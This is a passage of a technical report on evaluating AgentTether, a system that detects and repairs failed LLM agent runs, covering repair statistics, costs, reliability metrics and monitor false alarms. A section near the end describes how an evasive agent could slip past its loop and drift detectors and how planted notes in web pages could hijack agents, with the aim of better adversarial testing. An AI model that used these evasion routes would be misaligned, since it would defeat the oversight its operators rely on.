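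2. Choose the sample size according to the smallest change that matters. If 20% of tasks change outcome between paired runs, it takes about 625 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain at the usual 5% level. About 30 tasks are enough to detect a 26-point loss, even if 30% of outcomes change. The pilot of 50 to 100 tasks that Vasudev and colleagues recommend can therefore catch a disaster but will usually miss a modest gain. Estimating the disruption rate to within 10 points takes about 100 unaided successes, or some 900 runs for an agent that succeeds as rarely as theirs did in ALFWorld.

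3. Set a minimum step before which the software won't intervene. Step 2 is a reasonable start, but the pilot should also try later ones, since a long delay removed the benefit on ALFWorld. Checks on irreversible actions should apply from the first step.

4. Switch the intervention on only if recoveries outnumber disruptions by more than chance would explain, after giving extra weight to disruptions that cost more. If disruptions dominate and the results of a run can be discarded, a second run with a good judge is probably a better use of the money. If the agent fails often but warnings rarely save it, try handing the task to a stronger model or a person.

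5. Limit the number of interventions in each run, and stop intervening once the agent has made the correction. If the limit is reached without progress, pause the run for a person instead of repeating the warning.

6. After deployment, leave a random share of runs without the intervention and keep comparing the two groups. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) describes a system that does this every 50 runs by default and loosens any rule that lowers success. Repeating a test at the 5% level indefinitely will eventually produce a false alarm, so fix the number of checks in advance and divide the error rate among them, for example five checks at 1% each. Switch the intervention off if any check shows a net loss at that level.

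## Measuring repair and stating only what was shown

The repair rate is the share of initially failed tasks that succeed in a later attempt. A high rate can come from a good repair method or from tasks that would have succeeded on a second try anyway. The repair rate also leaves out tasks that succeeded at first. The AgentTether experiments illustrate both problems and include enough detail to separate much of the method's effect from the effect of retrying.

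### AgentTether's repair rates

Zhao and colleagues ran Qwen3.7-max once on each of the 261 τ-bench tasks and kept the 123 it failed. Every method started from these failures and had at most three more attempts per task. Blind retry gave the agent no new information. Outcome feedback gave it the benchmark's assessment of its previous run. In Reflexion, an earlier method, the agent wrote its own critique of the failed run and read it before trying again. The table shows how many tasks each method repaired.

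| Domain | Failed tasks | Blind retry | Outcome feedback | Reflexion | AgentTether, guidance alone | AgentTether, with supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 26 | 23 (88%) | 22 (85%) | 23 (88%) | 24 (92%) | 25 (96%) |
| Airline | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) | 10 (71%) | 11 (79%) | 11 (79%) |
| Banking | 83 | 22 (27%) | 17 (20%) | 22 (27%) | 39 (47%) | 49 (59%) |
| All | 123 | 53 (43.1%) | 48 (39.0%) | 55 (44.7%) | 74 (60.2%) | 85 (69.1%) |

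The full system repaired 32 more tasks than blind retry, and 27 of those were in Banking. In Retail it repaired 96% of the failures, but that was only two more than the 23 that blind retry repaired. Most Retail failures were evidently unstable, so almost any method that retried the task would have had a high repair rate there.

Neither Reflexion nor outcome feedback did better than blind retry on Banking, so extra text about the failure was not enough. This is a point in favour of AgentTether's diagnosis. Zhao and colleagues suggest that outcome feedback may direct the agent to the symptoms of a failure instead of the decision that caused it. The agent's wrong diagnosis in the cheque run fits this explanation. But outcome feedback trailed blind retry by only five tasks overall, a gap that chance could easily produce.

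The results are stronger with a second model, GPT-5.4, which failed 86 of the 97 Banking tasks at first. AgentTether repaired 56 of them (65%), and guidance alone repaired 52. Blind retry repaired about 15 (17%), judging by the reported difference. AgentTether used the same settings for both models, so its advantage on Banking doesn't seem to depend on tuning for one agent.

Most repairs came on the first guided attempt, which accounted for 36 of the 49 with Qwen3.7-max and 47 of the 56 with GPT-5.4. With either model, one guided attempt repaired more Banking tasks than three blind ones. This comparison is perhaps the best evidence for the method, because it doesn't rely on later guided attempts.

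### How precise the rates are

A repair rate from 83 tasks is only an estimate of the rate on similar tasks. If p̂ is the observed rate, n the number of tasks and z = 1.96, Wilson's formula gives an approximate 95% interval:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Repairing 49 of 83 tasks gives a rate of 59.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 69%. Blind retry repaired 22 of the 83, and its interval runs from 18% to 37%. On Airline, 11 repairs in 14 tasks are compatible with a rate anywhere from 52% to 92%.

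Both methods attempted the same tasks, so a paired test is better than comparing the intervals. The published counts don't show which tasks AgentTether and blind retry both repaired. In the least favourable case for AgentTether, the two had no Banking repairs in common, so AgentTether alone repaired 49 tasks and blind retry alone repaired 22. Even then, chance would produce a split this uneven about 0.2% of the time, so AgentTether's advantage on Banking is unlikely to be luck.

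The other two domains can't support the same claim. Even in the most favourable case, where AgentTether repaired every task that blind retry did, the split would be 3 to 0 on Airline (p = 0.25) and 2 to 0 on Retail (p = 0.5).

These intervals treat the tasks as a random sample from a larger set of similar tasks. They don't account for how the results might differ with another bank, other tools or real customers. They also don't correct for any advantage AgentTether gained because DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote its diagnoses and played the customer. The diagnoses might suit that customer unusually well. Reflexion couldn't gain this advantage, because the agent's own model wrote its critiques.

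### What happened without each component

Zhao and colleagues also tested the system without the offline detector, the graph transformer that learned from successful runs. Banking repairs fell from 49 to 23. This left 27.7% of the Banking failures repaired, compared with 26.5% for blind retry. Overall, repairs fell from 85 to 57.

This reduced version kept the second detector, the analyst, Repair Memory and supervision, yet it repaired only one more Banking task than an agent with no help. Guidance from a poor diagnosis may do as much harm as good, and supervision could increase the harm by holding the agent to that guidance. The result is also surprising because nearly all of the detector's training runs were terminal and coding tasks, and none came from τ-bench. Zhao and colleagues converted the runs to a common format that preserves their structure, such as the order of steps and whether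 calls succeeded. They argue that the detector learns what normal execution looks like rather than the rules of particular tools.

Removing this detector shows that the full system needs it. Zhao and colleagues did not test a version without the second detector, so its contribution is unclear.

Without Repair Memory, the system repaired only 29 Banking tasks across all three reruns. The complete system had repaired 36 in the first rerun alone, before there were any earlier corrections to preserve. Repair Memory's main purpose is to carry successful corrections from one rerun to the next, so removing it should have left most of those 36 repairs intact. The supervising software also reads Repair Memory, so the memory may have been useful from the beginning. Chance differences between reruns may also explain some of the gap. Running each version several times would help to distinguish these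 two explanations.

### What the repairs cost

| Average per initially failed task | Blind retry | Guidance alone | Guidance and supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent turns | 66.5 | 59.3 | 56.4 |
| Tokens | 1,376,000 | 1,153,000 | 1,197,000 |
| Minutes | 16.3 | 13.5 | 15.6 |

AgentTether used about 13% fewer tokens than blind retry, even counting those used by its analyst and verifier. Dividing total tokens by the number of repaired tasks gives about 1.7 million for AgentTether and 3.2 million for blind retry.

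The saving comes from needing fewer attempts, because a task is not rerun once it is repaired, while an unsolved task uses all three reruns. On Banking, the repair counts imply a total of 164 to 177 reruns for AgentTether and 205 to 249 for blind retry. Agents therefore took at least 34 turns per rerun with AgentTether and at most 34 with blind retry, so individual guided attempts were, if anything, slightly longer.

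A developer who can rerun a task only once shouldn't expect the same saving. The benefit also depends on the domain. In Airline, adding supervision to guidance increased tokens from 94,000 to 102,000 per task without any net gain in repairs. The token counts combine models that may have different prices, and they exclude the simulated customer's tokens. Training the offline detector takes additional compute, though this can be spread over many tasks.

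### From repaired tasks to all tasks

A service has to handle every request, not just those that fail at first, so the successful first attempts belong in the total.

| Domain | Tasks | Succeeded at first | Within four attempts, blind retry | Within four attempts, AgentTether |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 114 | 88 | 111 | 113 |
| Airline | 50 | 36 | 44 | 47 |
| Banking | 97 | 14 | 36 | 63 |
| All | 261 | 138 (52.9%) | 191 (73.2%) | 223 (85.4%) |

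AgentTether's advantage over blind retry is 26 percentage points among the failed tasks and 12 points among all tasks. The 12-point figure is closer to what a service operator would notice.

Even 85.4% is not the chance that a single run will succeed. A task counts as solved if any of up to four attempts succeeded, and the benchmark identified the successful one. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance on every attempt. It will succeed at least once in four attempts with probability

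1 − 0.5⁴ = 94%,

although half of its runs still fail. The chance that all four succeed is only 6%.

The agent may also fail some repaired tasks if it runs them again with the same final guidance. One success doesn't show how often it would succeed. To estimate single-run reliability, researchers could run all 261 tasks several times with that guidance and count every attempt. The test needs to include the tasks that the agent completed at first, because it completed some of them by luck and the new guidance may make it fail others.

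### The "oracle-free" label

In software testing, an oracle is a way to tell a correct result from a wrong one. Zhao and colleagues call AgentTether oracle-free, by which they mean it needs no ground-truth answers or tests. In their experiments, however, it relied on τ-bench's outcome check in three ways.

The check selected the tasks, because AgentTether repaired only runs that had failed. It also ended the repair loop as soon as an attempt passed, so AgentTether could not replace a success with a failure. Finally, it gave the analyst evidence of how the outcome was wrong, in addition to the suspicious parts of the trace.

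Training the offline detector also required some knowledge of outcomes, because it used only resolved runs, which someone or something had to identify as successful.

The label is accurate in a narrower sense, since AgentTether needs no examples with the faulty step marked and its guidance leaves out the exact values that would solve the task. But in their comparison, Zhao and colleagues withhold the label from SelfDebug, a method that reruns code against tests, even though AgentTether's repair loop also stops when a test passes. "Needs no step labels" would be a fairer description of AgentTether.

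Zhao and colleagues don't specify how detailed the evidence about the outcome is, so it is unclear how much the analyst gains from it. Access to the benchmark's assessment can't explain the whole result, since the agents that received it directly did no better than blind retry, but an analyst with the trace might make better use of it. Testing a version whose analyst learned only that the run had failed would show how much the additional detail helps.

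### What could replace the outcome check

A bank that used AgentTether on ordinary requests, which come with no outcome check, would need other software or people to decide which runs had failed and when a repair had worked.

Ordinary software can partly verify whether some requests were carried out. For the $25 cheque, it can look up whether the deposit posted and the Green account closed. This would catch the original failure but miss a false statement about fees. It would also miss a deposit of the wrong amount unless the software compared the amount with the customer's request.

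A language model can grade qualities that fixed rules can't check. Google's *Agent and model evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA* describes a service that scores live sessions against a rubric without a reference answer. Google recommends using the same scoring in tests and in production, so that a fall in the score indicates a problem with the agent rather than a change in measurement. This is sensible, but the score may also fall because customers have started making harder requests. A grader that consistently misses a certain error will miss it in both tests and production.

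Google's *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent*, which describes a process for testing and improving agents, treats the scores of such graders as a directional signal and not as ground truth. This matters more in a repair loop than in a single evaluation. Suppose a grader wrongly passes 10% of failed runs, with each mistake independent of the others. A task that the agent never solves goes through four checks, so the chance that the grader accepts at least one of the failed attempts is

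1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%.

AgentTether left 38 of the 261 tasks unsolved. With this grader, it would wrongly report about 13 of them as solved. It could also stop too soon on tasks that a later attempt would have repaired. If the grader wrongly failed 10% of the successful runs, AgentTether would start repairing about 14 of the 138 tasks that needed no repair, and in real use it might repeat payments already made in those runs.

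The independence assumption matters because an agent that makes the same mistake four times may get the same verdict each time. That would reduce the number of tasks that wrongly pass but make the grader's mistakes harder to find.

Google also uses separate parts of the process to propose a fix and to grade it. A bank could go further and have people inspect a random sample of runs, including those the grader passed, because inspecting only the failed runs would not show how often the grader passes a bad one. If they found failures in 10 of 200 passed runs, the bank could estimate that roughly 5% of its apparent successes were wrong.

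Researchers could test AgentTether under these conditions by hiding the benchmark's check until the end. A substitute for that check would select the failed runs, supply the evidence and stop the loop, and the hidden check would score only the final result.

### Reliability as more than average success

Two agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser and colleagues, divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, following practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It measures these dimensions with twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

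Consistency concerns whether an agent behaves the same way under the same conditions. If p̂ₜ is the share of repeated runs in which the agent solves task t, the outcome consistency over T tasks is

C = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)².

Suppose one agent solves the same half of its tasks on every run and fails the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving each task. Both succeed 50% of the time, but with enough runs the first gets a consistency of 1 and the second gets 0. The first agent is much easier to use, because its operator can learn which tasks to give to someone else.

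This metric needs a fair number of runs per task, because with K runs, a task that the agent has a 50% chance of passing scores 1/K on average instead of 0. With only two runs, the second agent would therefore score about 0.5 for consistency.

The other consistency metrics measure whether the agent took similar actions across runs, whether it took them in a similar order, and how much its costs varied. An auditor may care about these even when every run succeeds.

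Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. Rabanser and colleagues measure it under tool failures, harmless changes to the environment such as reordered data fields, and instructions reworded without changing their meaning. An agent whose success rate drops from 60% to 48% when tools time out has a fault robustness of 0.8.

Predictability concerns whether the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to its success. Rabanser and colleagues measure it with the Brier score,

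P = 1 − (1/T) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where cᵢ is the agent's confidence on task i and yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that is 90% confident and fails adds 0.81 to the sum of errors, while one that is 60% confident and fails adds 0.36.

They describe all four dimensions as independent of raw capability, but the Brier score depends partly on how often an agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence scores 0.95, while one that succeeds half the time and always reports 50% confidence scores 0.75. Both are perfectly calibrated, so comparing agents with different success rates also requires the separate calibration metric.

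Safety, in this framework, covers how often an agent breaks a constraint and how severe the consequences are. The score is

1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation).

Rabanser and colleagues compute an overall reliability score as the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does the worst possible damage in the other 1% would still score 0.99 on safety. They instead treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard limit.

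In an evaluation of 15 models on two benchmarks, reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy improved more. Repair rates could likewise rise with little improvement in reliability. AgentTether's published results cover success, turns, tokens and time, but they don't show whether a repaired agent succeeds consistently, handles a tool failure or can predict when it will fail again.

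### When the monitor has the same blind spots

A monitor adds less protection if it tends to fail on the same tasks as its agent. Suppose an agent fails 20% of its runs and a monitor misses 10% of failures in general. If the monitor's mistakes are independent of the agent's, 2% of all runs will contain an undetected failure. But if the agent and the monitor misread the same policy documents, the monitor may miss half of the agent's failures, which would leave an undetected failure in 10% of all runs.

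Zhao and colleagues reduced this risk by using a different model for the analyst and verifier than for the agent. But models from different families can still share training data and tendencies, so their mistakes may not be independent. The simplest test is to have people or a deterministic check identify the agent's naturally occurring failures, then measure how many the monitor misses.

### What 100 runs without a failure can show

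Good results in a small test can't rule out rare failures. If an agent fails with probability p on each run, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean test, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295.

An agent with no failures in 100 runs may still fail almost 3% of the time. At that rate, a service handling 10,000 requests a day would have nearly 300 failures. For larger tests without failures, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a close estimate of the highest plausible failure rate. Showing that an agent fails in fewer than one run in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

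The same reasoning applies to harm from an intervention. Supervision disrupted none of the 24 Retail tasks that AgentTether had repaired with guidance alone, but a true disruption rate of almost 12% could still have produced that result.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the work the agent will do. Running 10 tasks 10 times each gives 100 runs, but if none of the tasks involves a closed account, the runs provide no evidence about closed accounts. Testers may also need to search deliberately for rare, serious failures, for example by writing requests that make an irreversible mistake more likely. The failure rate on those requests is not the rate in ordinary use.

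### Why most alarms can be false

A detector's value also depends on how often the agent fails. Consider a detector with 90% sensitivity, which means that it flags 90% of failed runs, and 90% specificity, which means that it leaves 90% of successful runs alone. If the agent fails 5% of the time, 1,000 runs contain 50 failures and 950 successes. The detector correctly flags 45 failures and wrongly flags 95 successes, so

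45 / (45 + 95) = 32%

of its alarms are right. The other two thirds interrupt runs that were going well.

On the first attempts in Banking, where 83 of 97 runs failed, about 98% of the same detector's alarms would be right. In Retail, where 26 of 114 failed, the figure would be 73%. The detector is the same in both cases, so a developer who reports a monitor's precision (the share of its alarms that are right) should also report the failure rate of the runs it was tested on.

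If 5% of runs fail and sensitivity stays the same, the detector can flag no more than 4.7% of successful runs for half of its alarms to be right. Checking each alarm before acting on it is another way to reduce false alarms. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, describes a monitor that first runs a statistical check on all traffic, which takes little compute, and then has a model examine the flagged sessions.

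If the second stage also had 90% sensitivity and specificity, and its errors were independent of the first stage's, it would keep about 40 of the 45 true alarms and 10 of the 95 false ones. Around four fifths of the remaining alarms would be correct. But the two stages together would catch 81% of the failures instead of 90%. The second stage can't recover failures the first one missed, and it would remove fewer false alarms if both stages flag the same harmless oddities.

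### Old failures and new sessions

A fix that works on the failures that prompted it may not work on others. According to InfoQ's *Google Open Sources Ambient Quality Agent (AQuA)* (2026), Google has released software that examines an agent's production sessions, verifies recurring failure patterns, and looks for their causes in the version of the source code that was running. Developers then changed the agent's prompts and replayed 32 sessions. The agent bypassed seat selection in 2 of them, down from 15, and left out a dietary preference in none, down from 7.

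The changes very probably worked on these sessions, since the improvements are too large to dismiss as chance. If the agent still had a 7-in-32 chance of omitting the preference in each session, it would get through all 32 without an omission only about once in 2,500 tries.

The results are much weaker evidence about future sessions. Even if the 32 sessions were a random sample of new traffic, zero omissions would be compatible with an omission rate of up to 9%. A replay also repeats old requests, so the developers could have fitted the prompt to those customers' wording. A stronger instruction to offer seat selection might annoy a customer who has already chosen a seat, or interfere with a booking that has no seats to choose. Google warns in its description of its quality process that a fix that looks better on a few examples may break others.

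In a better test, the developers would set some sessions aside before anyone looked for patterns. They would write the fix from the remaining sessions, then run both the old and the new prompt on the ones set aside, which should include both successful and failed sessions. Later traffic provides another test, since customers' requests change. Google likewise warns that an agent that passes every test can drift on inputs that no test case covers.

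AgentTether's repair rates also concern old failures, since it diagnoses a failed task and then retries the same task. That is the right test for a system meant to fix individual failed requests, but it doesn't show that a repair for one customer helps the next. DeFA's test on new spreadsheet tasks came closer to showing such transfer.

### Mistakes and deliberate evasion

Almost all of these measurements concern agents that make mistakes while trying to do their task. Rabanser and colleagues explicitly exclude adversarial attacks from their definition of reliability. A monitor that does well on honest mistakes may do badly against an attacker or an agent trying to avoid detection, because neither has to produce the kind of errors the monitor was built to recognise.

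An evasive agent could, for example, get past AgentTether's loop detector by changing an unimportant argument in each repeated call, or past its drift detector by choosing a harmful action that closely resembles the correct one. AgentTether wasn't designed to handle either threat, and these weaknesses don't count against its results on ordinary failures.

How AgentTether sends corrections could also help an attacker. An agent that has learned to follow notes in its tool results might follow a false one in a web page or document. Software could reduce this risk by marking genuine corrections in a form that outside text can't reproduce, as long as the agent reliably checks for the mark.

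Average detection rates are a poor guide in this setting. If a monitor has a 90% chance of catching each attempt, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who can observe the monitor's responses may do better by finding a method that works and repeating it. A useful test would therefore give full knowledge of the monitor and enough time to adapt to both skilled people and agents instructed to evade it.

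### Claims and the evidence they need

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The method repairs failures better than trying again | Repair rates beside blind retry with the same number of attempts, separately by domain, with a paired test and intervals |
| A particular component is responsible | Several runs of the system with and without that component; for graph edges, rewired controls |
| Intervention does more good than harm | Counts of helped and hurt tasks, including tasks that the agent would have solved unaided |
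| The method saves money | The total cost of all attempts and all models, and the cost per repaired task |
| The agent is more reliable in a single run | Repeated runs on all tasks, with every attempt counted |
| The method works without an outcome check | A substitute that selects failures, informs the diagnosis and ends the loop, with the real check hidden until the final scoring |
| A fix works beyond the cases that inspired it | Old and new versions compared on sessions that nobody used to write the fix |
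| Failures occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs | About 3,000 independent, representative runs without a failure |
| An alarm usually means that a run is failing | The share of correct alarms at the failure rate expected in use |
| The monitor catches failures that the agent overlooks | The monitor's miss rate on the agent's own natural failures |
| The monitor withstands deliberate evasion | Tests by attackers and evasive agents that know how the monitor works and can adapt |
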